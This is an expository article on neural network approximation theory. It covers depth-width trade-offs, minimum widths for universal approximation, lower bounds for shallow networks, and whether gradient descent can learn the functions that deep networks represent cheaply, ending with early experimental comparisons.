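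The function is a slightly distorted pyramid, max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|). The edge of its base has 2^(d−1) points where the graph bends the way max(0, x, y) does at the origin, so one hidden layer can't match it near any of them. If no first-layer unit bends at such a point, the first layer is linear nearby and merges into the second, leaving only one hidden layer. Each of these points therefore needs a first-layer hyperplane through it. The distortion moves the points, by the same method as for the cube's corners, so that no hyperplane passes through more than d of them.

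This theorem has no exponential scale, but it doesn't extend to approximation. The undistorted pyramid differs from the target by at most 1/(32(d − 1)) at any point, and two hidden layers with 2d + 1 units compute that pyramid exactly. For 30 inputs, 61 units therefore come within 0.0011 of the target everywhere, while an exact match takes almost 18 million.

### From ReLUs to sigmoids

All these lower bounds for deep networks rely on the ReLU being straight on both sides of its bend. Telgarsky's 2016 theorem also covers step units, units that take a maximum, and piecewise polynomial activations, because a similar counting argument works for them. It doesn't cover the standard sigmoid, which curves everywhere. This curvature also prevents a first layer of sigmoids from being exactly linear on any of Safran's cubes, so the collapse fails.

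The savings carry over to sigmoid units more easily than the lower bounds do. The parabola 4x(1 − x), which equals 1 − (2x − 1)², folds the interval just as the tent does. Two sigmoid units can approximate the square, as in the four-unit network for xy, so 40 sigmoid units in 20 layers can also produce about a million crossings of the height 1/2. Each layer can multiply earlier errors by up to 4, so the squares must be very accurate, which requires very large output weights.

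If the output weights are limited, a simple argument gives a lower bound on the number of sigmoid units that one hidden layer needs. The sawtooth T^k rises and falls by a total of 2^k. A sigmoid unit only rises or only falls, so with an output weight of at most A, it adds at most A to the total movement of the output. To approximate T^k with uniform error ε, the network needs at least 2^k(1 − 2ε)/A units. For k = 20, ε = 0.1 and A = 100, that is 8,389 units.

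Without a limit on the weights, counting crossings hardly helps. If we set the output of n sigmoid units equal to 1/2 and clear the denominators, we get a sum of up to 2^n exponentials, which could have up to 2^n − 1 zeros. This count doesn't rule out as few as 21 units for T^20. Telgarsky reports that Schmitt tried a related approach with the parabola in 2000, but the known bounds for sigmoid networks were too loose to give an exponential gap.

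The circuit barrier applies almost directly to sigmoid networks with yes-or-no outputs. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* considers such networks with polynomially bounded weights and a clear margin between the two outputs. Up to a polynomial factor in size, these are equivalent to threshold circuits of the same depth with small weights. Proving an exponential gap between two and three hidden layers for these networks would therefore also prove a new theorem about threshold circuits.

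The savings from extra depth proved so far for these networks are polynomial. To decide whether the number of ones among n bits is odd, a sigmoid network needs at least on the order of n²/log² n connections with one hidden layer, but only on the order of n with two. Threshold circuits, which use step units, need more than order n connections at any fixed depth, so on this task the sigmoid's smoothness saves connections that a fixed number of extra layers of step units can't.

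## Can extra width make up for missing depth, or depth for width?

Extra width can make up for missing hidden layers with any nonpolynomial activation, because the universal approximation theorem holds with only one hidden layer. However, some functions then require exponentially many units. Extra depth can make up for missing width with far fewer parameters, provided that each layer has slightly more units than the network has inputs. If the layers are narrower than that, even unlimited depth is not enough.

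### One bump at a time

A narrow network can compute a sum of bumps by building them one after another. *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Lu, Pu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives the construction for ReLU networks with m inputs and m + 4 units in every layer. When the inputs are in the unit cube, m of these units pass them on unchanged, because ReLU(x) = x when x is not negative. Two units build the current bump. The last two hold running totals, one for bumps with positive heights and one for bumps with negative heights, because a ReLU can't output a negative number.

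Suppose the bump's box runs from aₖ to bₖ along input k. The network starts with B = 1 and sets it to 0 outside the box, one side at a time. For the right side, one layer computes u = ReLU(xₖ − bₖ + γ), which starts to rise a small distance γ before the edge. The next layer replaces B with ReLU(B − u/γ), which is 0 wherever xₖ ≥ bₖ. Two more layers handle the left side in a similar way. Repeating this for all m inputs takes 4m layers, after which B is 0 outside the box and 1 inside it, except within γ of the sides. One more layer adds the bump to a running total, and the network starts on the next box.

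Each bump therefore takes 4m + 1 layers of m + 4 units. Telgarsky's version with two hidden layers takes 4m + 1 ReLU units per bump, so the narrow network has m + 4 times as many units. The table uses a grid with ten cells per side and separate bumps.

| Inputs m | Bumps | Units with two hidden layers | Narrow network: width | Narrow network: layers | Narrow network: units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
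| 2 | 100 | 900 | 6 | 900 | 5,400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 13,000 | 7 | 13,000 | 91,000 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 4.1 × 10^11 | 14 | 4.1 × 10^11 | 5.7 × 10^12 |

The comparison can reverse if we count parameters instead. With two inputs and all connections between neighbouring layers counted, the narrow network has about 38,000 weights and biases, while the one with two hidden layers has about 83,000. Most of the weights in both networks are zero.

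The narrow network needs just as many bumps, so it still suffers from the curse of dimensionality. Its bumps also fall to 0 at the sides of their boxes, which leaves a thin gap along every wall between cells. Lu, Pu and colleagues therefore prove their theorem for the integral of the absolute error (L1 error) rather than for uniform error.

### How narrow can the layers be?

A simpler construction starts from a network with one hidden layer of k units and computes those units one at a time. Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, point out that this takes k layers of one unit each if the network has skip connections, which link layers that are not neighbours, so that each unit can receive the inputs and contribute to the output directly. Without skip connections, every layer also needs m units to carry the m inputs and one to carry the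 running total, so the width is m + 2. This network has the same uniform error as the original, so the gaps between bumps are no longer a problem.

Kidger and Lyons (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*, prove that a width of m + q + 1 is enough to approximate continuous functions with m inputs and q outputs, given enough depth. Their theorem covers the sigmoid and every other continuous nonpolynomial activation with a continuous, non-zero derivative at some point. Near that point the activation is almost straight, so a unit can pass on a number with very little distortion. For polynomial activations of degree two or more, a width of m + q + 2 is enough. Extra width can't make up for missing depth with these activations, because a network with one hidden layer can't approximate all continuous functions, however wide it is.

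For the ReLU, Hanin and Sellke save another unit. Their network carries the inputs and a single value y. Each layer replaces y with max(y, ℓ(x)) or min(y, ℓ(x)), where ℓ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. One unit is enough because max(y, ℓ) = ℓ + ReLU(y − ℓ), and the next layer can add ℓ back from the inputs.

Two such steps can correct the output at a new point s without changing it at earlier points. The network replaces y with

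max(min(y, f(s) + ℓ), f(s) − ℓ),

where ℓ is 0 at s and very large at all the earlier points. At s this equals f(s), while at the earlier points the limits are too far from y to have any effect. Such an ℓ exists whenever s lies outside the convex hull of the earlier points, so the corrections have to work outwards from the middle. For a continuous target, Hanin and Sellke correct small regions instead of points. If the target has a fixed Lipschitz constant, the number of layers grows at most like (1/ε)^(m+1). The width is m + 1, and they prove that this is the minimum for one output.

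### Why m units per layer are not enough

If the first layer has fewer than m units, moving the input in some direction changes none of their weighted sums, so the network's output is constant along that direction. If the target is the squared distance from the centre of the unit cube, it rises from 0 to at least 1/4 along any line through the centre, so the network is wrong by at least 1/8 somewhere. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) includes a proof that the first layer needs at least m units, whatever the activation function.

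The obstacle is less obvious with exactly m units per layer. Johnson (2018) explains it in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* using level sets, the sets of inputs that give the same output. A sigmoid never takes the same value twice, and tiny changes to the weights can make every layer's weighted sums reversible. (For the ReLU, we can also give the flat side a tiny slope.) The hidden layers together then bend and stretch the input space without merging any points.

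The output is a weighted sum of the last layer's values, so each level set corresponds to a flat slice through the image of the input space. With two inputs, the slice is a straight line or pieces of one, so it contains no closed loops. Each piece corresponds to a curve in the input plane that runs off to infinity in both directions.

The level curves near a bump's peak must form closed loops around it. Suppose the target is 1 at the centre of a square and 0 on a ring around it, and the network's output at the centre is v. The curve where the output equals v passes through the centre and runs off to infinity, so it must cross the ring. The network is therefore wrong by |1 − v| at the centre and by |v| where the curve crosses the ring, and at least one of these errors is 1/2 or more. The constant function 1/2 is wrong by only 1/2 at both places, so adding layers doesn't improve on it.

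Johnson illustrated this by training two networks to separate a cluster of points from a ring around it. The network with six layers of two units each produced a boundary that curved most of the way around the cluster but left a narrow gap. The network with one layer of three units enclosed the cluster. For any number of inputs m, a single layer of m + 1 sigmoid units can compute a function that no network of width m can approximate, however deep it is.

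*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) describes a similar obstacle in classification. Its example is two rings in three-dimensional space, linked like those of a chain. If every layer has three units with a continuous activation that only rises or only falls, no number of layers can transform the rings so that a plane separates them, because each layer either leaves them linked or makes them touch. A fourth unit adds a dimension in which the rings can be unlinked.

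Skip connections also remove the obstacle, because they let a network fold space. For example, adding x to 2 ReLU(−x) gives |x|, which folds a line in half. *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (Lin and Jegelka, 2018) shows that one ReLU per layer is enough if each layer adds its result to the values it received. The network still has to carry those values forward, and for L^p error on a bounded domain, it must carry at least as many as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is larger (*Minimum Block Width for Universal Approximation by Residual Neural Networks*, 2026).

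### The minimum depends on the error measure

The narrow neck in Johnson's experiment matters for uniform error, but its area can be as small as we like. So m units per layer are enough for average error on a bounded domain when m is at least 2. Kim, Min and Park (2023) proved this for the ReLU and similar activations in *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain*. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) extended it to the sigmoid and many other activations in *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions*. But on the whole space, the neck would extend to infinity and add infinite error, so ReLU networks again need m + 1 units per layer.

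With several outputs, the gap between average and uniform error can be larger. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020) found in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* that for L^p error on the whole space, the minimum width of ReLU networks with m inputs and q outputs is the larger of m + 1 and q. This formula gives 2 for one input and two outputs, but uniform error requires 3. If step units are added, the formula also holds for uniform error.

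The newest exact result for uniform error is in Chu and Weinkove (2026), *The minimal width of neural networks and immersions of real projective space*. Their simplest example is the function f(x, y) = (x² − y², 2xy), which has two inputs and two outputs. As the input goes once around the unit circle, the output goes around twice. After a tiny change, a network of width 3 would turn the input circle into a curve in three-dimensional space that never crosses itself, then project that curve onto a plane to give the output. To approximate f, the curve would have to wind twice around a cylinder, which is impossible without crossing itself. The minimum width is therefore 4, as Hwang had already proved.

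The table lists the known widths for m inputs and q outputs.

| Theorem | Activation | Error | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu, Pu and colleagues | ReLU | L1, whole space, one output | m + 4 is enough, m is not |
| Hanin and Sellke | ReLU | Uniform, bounded domain | Exactly m + 1 for one output, at most m + q in general |
| Kidger and Lyons | Sigmoid and most other nonpolynomials | Uniform, bounded domain | At most m + q + 1 |
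| Park and colleagues | ReLU | L^p, whole space | Exactly max(m + 1, q) |
| Kim, Min and Park | ReLU and similar activations | L^p, cube | Exactly max(m, q), if m + q ≥ 3 |
| Shin and colleagues | Sigmoid and many others | L^p, cube | Exactly max(m, q), if m + q ≥ 3 |
| Chu and Weinkove | ReLU | Uniform, bounded domain | Exactly m + q if m is 2, 3, 4, 7 or 8 and q ≤ m |

Chu and Weinkove don't expect m + q to be the minimum width for every m and every q up to m, but they have no counterexample. For the sigmoid with one output, theorems by Johnson and by Kidger and Lyons show that the minimum width is either m + 1 or m + 2.

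### Turning a wide network into a narrow one

A narrow network may need an enormous number of layers to approximate a function, so Lu, Pu and colleagues asked whether every wide ReLU network has a narrow equivalent of similar size. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* that it does. A network of width n with L layers, including the output layer, has on the order of n²L parameters. For any such network with m input variables, they build one of width 5m (or 10, if that is larger) with on the order of n²L² parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. The new network's output is within ε of the original's for all but a small fraction δ of inputs.

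The narrow network packs all the outputs of a layer into one number by joining their digits end to end, much like the digit interleaving described earlier. To compute each unit of the next layer, it extracts these outputs one at a time with Telgarsky's tent map, multiplies each by its weight, adds the product to a running sum, and packs the result into a new number. The extraction fails in thin strips where a digit jumps, so the network can be wrong on a fraction δ of the inputs. Making δ smaller requires larger weights but no more units.

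The saving in width depends on very high precision. With 1,000 units in a layer and 20 bits per output, the packed number has 20,000 bits, while a double-precision number holds 53. The largest weights also grow exponentially with n and L. Vardi and colleagues give a version with no weight above 2, but it has about nL times as many parameters and still has to represent the packed numbers.

They also give an exact conversion that doesn't pack digits. It computes the units one after another and recomputes every first-layer unit each time a second-layer unit needs it. For a fixed number of inputs and up to two hidden layers, the number of parameters grows by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be large. With two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, the original network has 10,501 parameters. The narrow network has width 8, about 40,000 layers and 2.9 million parameters.

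### Does depth matter more than width?

Replacing depth with width can require exponentially more units. One sawtooth function takes 40 units in 20 layers but more than a million in a single layer. Vardi and colleagues conclude from this contrast that depth matters more than width for what ReLU networks can express. Their theorem covers every wide network, but the exponential lower bounds apply only to particular deep ones, so the contrast is about the worst case. Many functions may gain little from depth.

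Narrowing a network has a known disadvantage, but it is small and depends on whether we count units or connections. Lu, Pu and colleagues found networks with two hidden layers of 2k² units each that no network with k + 1 hidden layers of width k^1.5 can match if its weights are bounded. The narrower network has more units when k is large, but only about a quarter as many connections between hidden layers, so their result doesn't show that a narrow network needs more parameters.

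The conclusion holds for parameter counts, as long as the network is wide enough for its inputs and outputs and precision is unlimited. It doesn't mean that a few extra layers can replace a wide one. The digit-packing conversion increases the number of layers from L to the order of n²L², because the network processes the original weights one at a time.

### The case for width

All the units in a layer can be computed at the same time, but each layer needs the output of the one before it. With enough parallel hardware, the wide bump network needs only two rounds of hidden-unit computations, however many bumps it has. The narrow version for ten inputs has 4.1 × 10^11 layers, so at a microsecond per layer it would take nearly five days to compute one output.

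Width can also make training easier. Lu, Pu and colleagues cite a theorem by Nguyen and Hein about networks with one sufficiently wide layer. In these networks, the training error is as low as it can be at almost every point where its slope is zero and the weight matrices have full rank.

Very narrow ReLU networks can fail before training begins. Suppose the weights are random, with positive and negative values equally likely, and all biases are zero. For a given input, each unit is then off with probability 1/2, so all six units in a layer are off with probability 1/64. If that happens in any layer, the input no longer affects the output. The two-input bump network has 900 layers, and the chance that every layer has at least one unit on is less than one in a million. Careful initialization or skip connections can avoid this problem.

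Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*, cite studies suggesting that narrow networks may generalize better and that extra width can hurt once a network has enough capacity. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether a wide or a narrow network representing the same function is easier to learn.

Long chains of layers also accumulate numerical errors, especially with sigmoids. To pass on a number x, a sigmoid unit can compute σ(hx) for a small h, and the next layer can recover x approximately as 4(σ(hx) − 1/2)/h. For x = 1 and h = 0.01, the curvature of the sigmoid causes an error of about 8 × 10^(−6) per layer, which adds up to about 0.007 over 900 layers. A smaller h reduces this error but magnifies rounding errors, because the next layer divides by h. With two hidden layers, the inputs go straight to the first layer, so the network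 doesn't have to copy them.

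## Can training find the functions that depth makes cheap?

So far, every network's weights were either chosen by hand or proven to exist. Gradient descent, the standard training method, has to find them from a random start. It can learn some of the functions that deeper networks represent with fewer neurons, but it fails on others, even when the network could represent the function exactly.

### Training a bump network

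Gradient descent is unlikely to find the bump network, because a steep unit's output is flat almost everywhere. With a first-layer weight of 1,000, changing a unit's bias has at least 40 percent of its maximum effect only for inputs within 0.002 of the edge, which are about 0.4 percent of uniformly distributed inputs.

With two hidden layers, even fewer inputs give a useful gradient for a given edge, because moving an edge noticeably changes the output only along the side of its own bump, and the second layer makes that side steeper. On the 10 by 10 grid with separate bumps and a gain of 20, only about one input in 12,500 gives a useful gradient for a given edge. With 1,000 training examples, more than 90 percent of the edges get no useful gradient from any example.

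Even with unlimited examples, steep units train slowly. Suppose a unit has weight w and output weight 1, and the network's output is wrong by 1 around the unit's edge. Averaged over uniform inputs, the slope of half the squared error with respect to the bias is about 1/w, but moving the edge by 0.1 requires changing the bias by 0.1w. With a step size of 1, gradient descent needs about 0.1w² steps to do this, or 10 steps for w = 10 and 100,000 for w = 1,000. Training could start with gentle units and steepen them later, but it would still have to turn four randomly oriented units into two perpendicular pairs for every bump.

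We can avoid these problems by fixing the edges on a grid and training only the heights. But then each height depends almost entirely on the examples in its own cell. On the 10 by 10 grid, it takes about 520 random examples on average before every cell has one. With ten inputs there are 10^10 cells, and a million examples reach at most one cell in 10,000. The network can fit all million examples, but almost every new input falls in a cell that had no training examples.

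No training method can avoid this problem entirely if the uniform error has to be small. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn any ReLU network of a given size. For networks with ten inputs, two hidden layers of up to 30 units and no weight above 1, a method needs at least 6 × 10^17 examples to guarantee a uniform error of 1/1024, even if it chooses each example after seeing the earlier ones. A small network can put a narrow bump anywhere, and a method can't detect the bump if every example misses it.

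For a small L2 error, the number of examples need only grow polynomially with the number of inputs. Berner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a wavy function of one input. After training on 1,000 examples, their network had an average absolute error of 0.0028 but a largest error of 0.19.

### Memorising symbols

Lapedes and Farber warned in 1987 that bumps can fit a training set without predicting well. They called separate bumps "a very poor method for obtaining correct predictions on new input data" when the inputs are symbols coded as bits. With real-valued inputs, such as past values of a time series, a new input usually lies between earlier ones, where neighbouring bumps join into a surface. But strings of bits are the corners of a cube, and no corner lies between the others, so the network has to extrapolate to new inputs.

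In the "exclusive or" example, two bumps, at (0, 1) and (1, 0), take eight units in the first hidden layer and two in the second. The network with two step units described at the beginning instead forms a single ridge through both points.

Suppose the training set contains every case except (1, 0). The bump method makes one bump, at (0, 1), and wrongly answers 0 at (1, 0). The ridge extends from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and gives the right answer there. A single unit that switches on when x₂ − x₁ reaches 0.5 also fits the three examples, but it gets (1, 0) wrong. So a ridge can predict new cases correctly, but training may fit the examples without finding the right ridge.

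The difference grows with the number of bits. Parity is 1 when the number of ones is odd. For ten bits, building it from bumps takes 512 bumps of 21 units each, or 10,752 units. Ten step units in one hidden layer can compute it if each receives the sum of the bits and their output weights alternate in sign. Lapedes and Farber left open why sigmoid networks often extrapolate well on symbolic tasks.

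### Learning from averages

Parity takes few units, but gradient descent has trouble finding it when we don't know which bits matter. Theorists explain this with statistical queries, a model of learning from a 1998 paper by Kearns. A statistical-query algorithm specifies a quantity that depends on an input and its label, and receives its average over all inputs, to within some tolerance. The algorithm has no access to individual examples.

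Gradient descent on the full input distribution fits this model, because each derivative of the average error is an average of this kind. The tolerance represents sampling noise. An average over n examples is typically off by about 1/√n, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about a million examples.

Suppose the input has 50 bits, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is the product of the bits in an unknown subset. There are about 10^15 subsets, and the products for any two of them are uncorrelated. For any query quantity between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all these products add up to at most 1, so at most a million of the correlations can exceed 0.001 in absolute value. For every other subset, the algorithm can receive the same answer as if the labels were random. Each query therefore rules out at most about one subset in a billion.

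With slightly more than 50 examples, we can usually find the subset by solving linear equations mod 2. This method combines individual examples, which a statistical-query algorithm can't do.

### Targets that shallow networks can't begin to approximate

*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) relates failures of this kind to what shallow networks can approximate. The target functions form a sequence of increasing difficulty, such as sawtooths with 2^n pieces for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A class of networks weakly approximates the sequence if it does better than a trivial predictor by a margin that shrinks no faster than one over a polynomial in n.

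Their theorem on gradient descent applies to targets on a cube with a fixed number of inputs. If networks with two hidden layers can't weakly approximate the targets, even when their width grows faster than any polynomial in n, then gradient descent makes almost no progress in polynomially many steps. This holds for training a network of any depth, even one that can represent the targets exactly.

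The proof uses the fact that, when the number of inputs is fixed, two hidden layers can approximate any function of limited slope, for example with a grid of bumps. With standard random initial weights, the derivative of the network's output with respect to each weight is a function of the input with limited slope. If the target had a noticeable correlation with one of these derivatives, a network with two hidden layers could weakly approximate the target by approximating that derivative. The proof assumes that no such network can weakly approximate the target, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target must be tiny.

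We can check this for a sawtooth whose labels alternate between 1 and −1 on 2^n equal intervals. If a function of x has slope at most L, its products with the labels nearly cancel between neighbouring intervals, and their average is at most L/2^(n+1). For n = 50, this bound is about 4 × 10^(−16) times L, close to the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. Malach and colleagues therefore consider it impractical to scale the gradient up to a fixed length.

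Malach and colleagues attribute the failure to the steepness of the targets. The theorem requires exact gradients for the uniform distribution and an activation with a smooth derivative, so it doesn't directly cover the ReLU. It also doesn't extend to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a few examples. Malach and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Abbe and Sandon that training a specially designed network on one example per step can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm, including one that learns parity by solving linear equations.

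Malach and colleagues prove that an efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn a class of targets slightly better than guessing if and only if there is one list of polynomially many features such that, for every target in the class, some weighted sum of the features is a weak approximation. The features could be hidden units with frozen weights. No such list exists for the parities of all subsets of n bits.

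The same has been conjectured, but not yet proved, for shallow networks in general. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, proved that gradient descent fails on certain fractal patterns that shallow networks can barely predict better than chance, and conjectured that it fails on all targets that shallow networks predict this poorly. The 2021 paper proposes a version for statistical queries, in which networks with one hidden layer of polynomial width replace the feature list. The conjecture applies only to sufficiently varied classes of targets, because an algorithm that always returns the same function trivially "learns" that function.

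Malach and colleagues prove this version for one family of functions. Each function is an inner product mod 2, like the slowly varying target described earlier, but taken over only an unknown subset of the positions. Networks with two hidden layers can compute all these functions, but networks with one hidden layer of polynomial width can't weakly approximate those that use a fixed share of the positions. No efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn the family.

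There is also evidence that some networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn to high accuracy. Berner and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem by Chen and colleagues that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn every polynomial-width ReLU network with two hidden layers to a small L2 error.

These results don't settle what happens with thin shells, balls or Daniely's wave. One hidden layer can't approximate those targets accurately, but it seems able to approximate them weakly. In 2021, it was still open whether a deeper network could learn them to any accuracy through training.

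### Balls and quadratic features

In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, Safran and Lee showed that gradient descent can learn the indicator of a ball with a radius between 1 and 2 when the input distribution is the same in every direction. The network has a hidden layer of sigmoid-shaped units with fixed random weights, followed by a single output unit that clips its value to the range from 0 to 1. Because the hidden units point in random directions, a weighted sum of them can be nearly a function of distance alone. Gradient descent trains only the output unit's weights, and with high probability it reaches any desired error in polynomially many steps.

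The polynomial bounds are still very large. The theorem assumes at least 12,000^4 hidden units, or about 2 × 10^16, and a number of examples that grows roughly as the cube of the width. Safran and Lee didn't try to reduce these constants.

Two lower bounds apply to a network without the clipping unit. The first is for heavy-tailed inputs. It adapts Safran and Shamir's d^(−4) bound for balls and holds for any training method. The second is for bounded inputs and covers standard gradient descent at larger errors. For a fixed error ε, training time must grow at least as fast as a power of d whose exponent is proportional to 1/√ε. This bound becomes exponential in d only when ε shrinks to about 1/d².

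Nichani, Damian and Lee (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks*, prove that training can also find a feature other than distance. Their targets have the form g(q(x)), where q is an unknown weighted sum of products xᵢxⱼ, g is a function of one variable, and the inputs are uniform on a sphere. For example, q can be the squared length of x within an unknown half of the dimensions minus its squared length in the other half. Their theorem requires far fewer examples than Safran and Lee's, which by their count requires order d^36.

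Training proceeds one layer at a time. The first layer keeps its random weights. The second layer's weights start at zero and are updated with a single gradient step on one set of examples. The output weights are then trained on a second set to fit g.

Because the network outputs 0 before this step, the gradient for each second-layer weight is proportional to the average product of the target and a first-layer unit's output. The step therefore gives the second layer a smoothed copy of the target. Smoothing shrinks higher-degree components the most, and for these targets the largest remaining part is nearly a multiple of q(x).

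The size of this multiple depends on the average slope of g when its input is normally distributed, and the theorem requires this average not to shrink as d grows. The average slope is 0.61 for g(z) = sin z, 0.00002 for sin(5z), and about 2 × 10^(−21) for sin(10z). So the rapid oscillation that makes a function hard for one hidden layer to approximate can also prevent this kind of training from finding the function's inner feature.

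Up to logarithmic factors, training needs about d⁴ examples, or d² if the first layer's activation has no constant or linear part. If g is a polynomial of degree p, networks with one hidden layer need about d^(2p) examples when they train like a model with fixed features. Nichani and colleagues conjecture that other ways of training one hidden layer also need more examples as p grows.

Their lower bound takes g(z) to be ReLU(z) minus a constant. To reach a squared error of ε, a network with one hidden layer needs a width or a largest weight of at least exp(Cε^(−1/2) log(dε)), for some constant C. For a fixed ε, this bound again grows only like a power of d. But a network with two hidden layers, trained on enough examples, reaches an error of order d^(−1/6). To match that error, a network with one hidden layer needs a width or a largest weight that grows faster than any power of d. The difference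 becomes large only at very high d, because the exponent in the bound grows like d^(1/12) log d, and d^(1/12) is only about 3 when d is a million.

### Constant against logarithmic depth

In July 2026, Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, proved the first such separation between networks with any fixed number of layers and networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs. The inputs are d bits, each −1 or 1, where d is a power of two. For eight bits, one target is

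f = (f₁/2 + f₂/√2 + f₃)/√3,

with f₁ = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈, f₂ = x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈, and f₃ the product of all eight bits. Each level multiplies pairs of terms from the level below. In general there are log₂ d levels, which contribute equally to the average square of the target. The algorithm doesn't know which terms form pairs.

A statistical-query algorithm can find this target one level at a time, starting with the pairs of bits. With 1,024 bits, there are 523,776 possible pairs. The 512 pairs that belong to the target each have a correlation of 0.014 with it, and all the others have a correlation of zero. Once the algorithm has found the right pairs, it only needs to test products of these to find the groups of four, and so on. If the target were only the product of an unknown subset of bits, there would be no lower levels to find first, and the algorithm would face the parity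 problem again.

The training method, layerwise coordinate descent, builds the network one layer at a time. Each layer forms products of the inputs and the features found so far. Using a fresh set of examples, training adjusts the weight of one product at a time, then sets it to zero if it is small. The products with non-zero weights become inputs to the next layer. For these targets and a fixed accuracy, the formula in the theorem gives on the order of d^10 examples per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network doesn't have standard layers, but Ren and colleagues show how to convert it after training into one that does.

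The lower bound covers every network with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width, limited weights and a smooth activation such as the sigmoid. When d is large enough, each such network has a root-mean-square error of at least 1/4, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs 0. The proof shows that a polynomial of degree far below √d can closely approximate the network, but at least a third of the target's average square comes from products of √d or more bits.

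The limit on the weights is strict. Even with one hidden layer, the proof requires the norm of the weight matrix to grow more slowly than d^(1/512), which is about 1.03 for a million inputs. The theorem therefore describes what happens for extremely large d. It also doesn't cover ReLU networks.

A shallow network can still learn part of these targets. For bits that are −1 or 1, x₁x₂ = |x₁ + x₂| − 1, so one hidden layer of d ReLUs can compute f₁ exactly. Subtracting f₁ from the target removes a fraction 1/log₂ d of its average square, which is enough for a weak approximation.

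### When the parts give a signal

In all three positive results, a shallow learner can detect part of the target before it has learned the rest. This suggests that depth is useful when shallow networks can approximate the target roughly but not accurately.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested this idea by varying the strength of the early signal on a fixed fractal. The fractal starts with a square and keeps a smaller rectangle in each corner, then repeats this within each rectangle, for five levels in all. Positive examples come from the pieces that remain, and negative examples from the gaps. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the five levels, a wide network of depth 5 trained on 50,000 examples reached almost zero error, and deeper networks did better than shallower ones. As more of the negative examples came from the finest gaps, the accuracy of the best depth-5 network fell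 sharply.

Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, state the idea as three informal conditions for training a deep network one layer at a time:

- The output correlates with the lower-level parts of the target.
- A lower layer doesn't overfit the higher-level parts while it learns from this signal.
- Fitting the signal gives the lower layer features that later layers can use.

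They prove that these conditions are enough for a model in which a label turns into a long sequence of symbols. At each of L levels, every symbol becomes s new symbols according to one of m rules. A deep convolutional network, which applies the same weights to each group of s symbols, learns to recover the label from roughly m^L examples. Earlier experiments and heuristic arguments suggest that a shallow network needs about m^(s^L) examples. With L = 3, s = 3 and m = 4, m^L is 64 and m^(s^L) is about 2 × 10^16. Nobody has proved the figure for shallow networks, and the deep network's design assumes that s is known.

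Training data can also supply the signal directly, through labels for intermediate concepts. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, assumes that each example has labels for many concepts, and that each concept is a simple function of the input or of simpler concepts. For a picture of a car, these could include wheels, windows and curved lines. A network with skip connections, trained layer by layer, then learns all the concepts efficiently, even in hierarchies that only very deep networks can compute. The labels don't need to show which concepts build on which. If examples had only the final label, the same task could be as hard as breaking a cipher.

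The three conditions are sufficient, but Ren, Dandi and colleagues don't claim they are necessary. The positive results rely on training layers separately, and some leave a layer at its random starting weights. People usually train all layers together, and nobody has yet proved a separation between constant and logarithmic depth for that case.

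## What do experiments on trained networks show about depth and width?

Extra layers usually make trained networks more accurate, but the gains are much smaller than the exponential savings in the theorems. The gains also often have other explanations, because a deeper network trains differently, takes longer to run and may have more weights. The theorems compare the best possible networks of each shape, which training may not find.

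### Early comparisons

The bump argument began as an explanation of a trained network. Lapedes and Farber trained a network with two hidden layers to forecast the Mackey–Glass equation,

dx/dt = 0.2 x(t − τ)/(1 + x(t − τ)^10) − 0.1 x(t),

where the rate of change depends on the value of x a time τ earlier. For τ = 30 the series is chaotic. The inputs were a handful of past values, six time steps apart. The network learned from 500 examples, and Lapedes and Farber tested it on 500 later points. For long forecasts, the best method was to predict six steps ahead and feed the predictions back in as inputs. They reported errors orders of magnitude below those of conventional methods such as fitted polynomials, although a new method without neural networks did about as well.

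The experiment didn't compare one hidden layer with two, and Lapedes and Farber didn't check whether the trained units formed bumps. This task would have needed relatively few bumps. The series settles onto a fractal set of dimension 3.5, so halving the side of the grid cells multiplies the number of cells that contain data by only about 11, however many inputs there are. But the only network output they plotted, for "exclusive or", was a ridge rather than a bump.

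Thomas and colleagues later compared one and two hidden layers on ten regression datasets, with 94 to 9,517 examples and up to 15 inputs. They tried every total number of hidden units from 1 to 64, dividing the units almost equally when there were two layers. For each total they kept the best of 30 training runs, then chose the best total. Two layers had the lower error on nine of the ten datasets. The average reduction was 5.7 percent, but the median was only 2.7 percent, because a 26 percent reduction on a dataset about airfoil noise raised the average.

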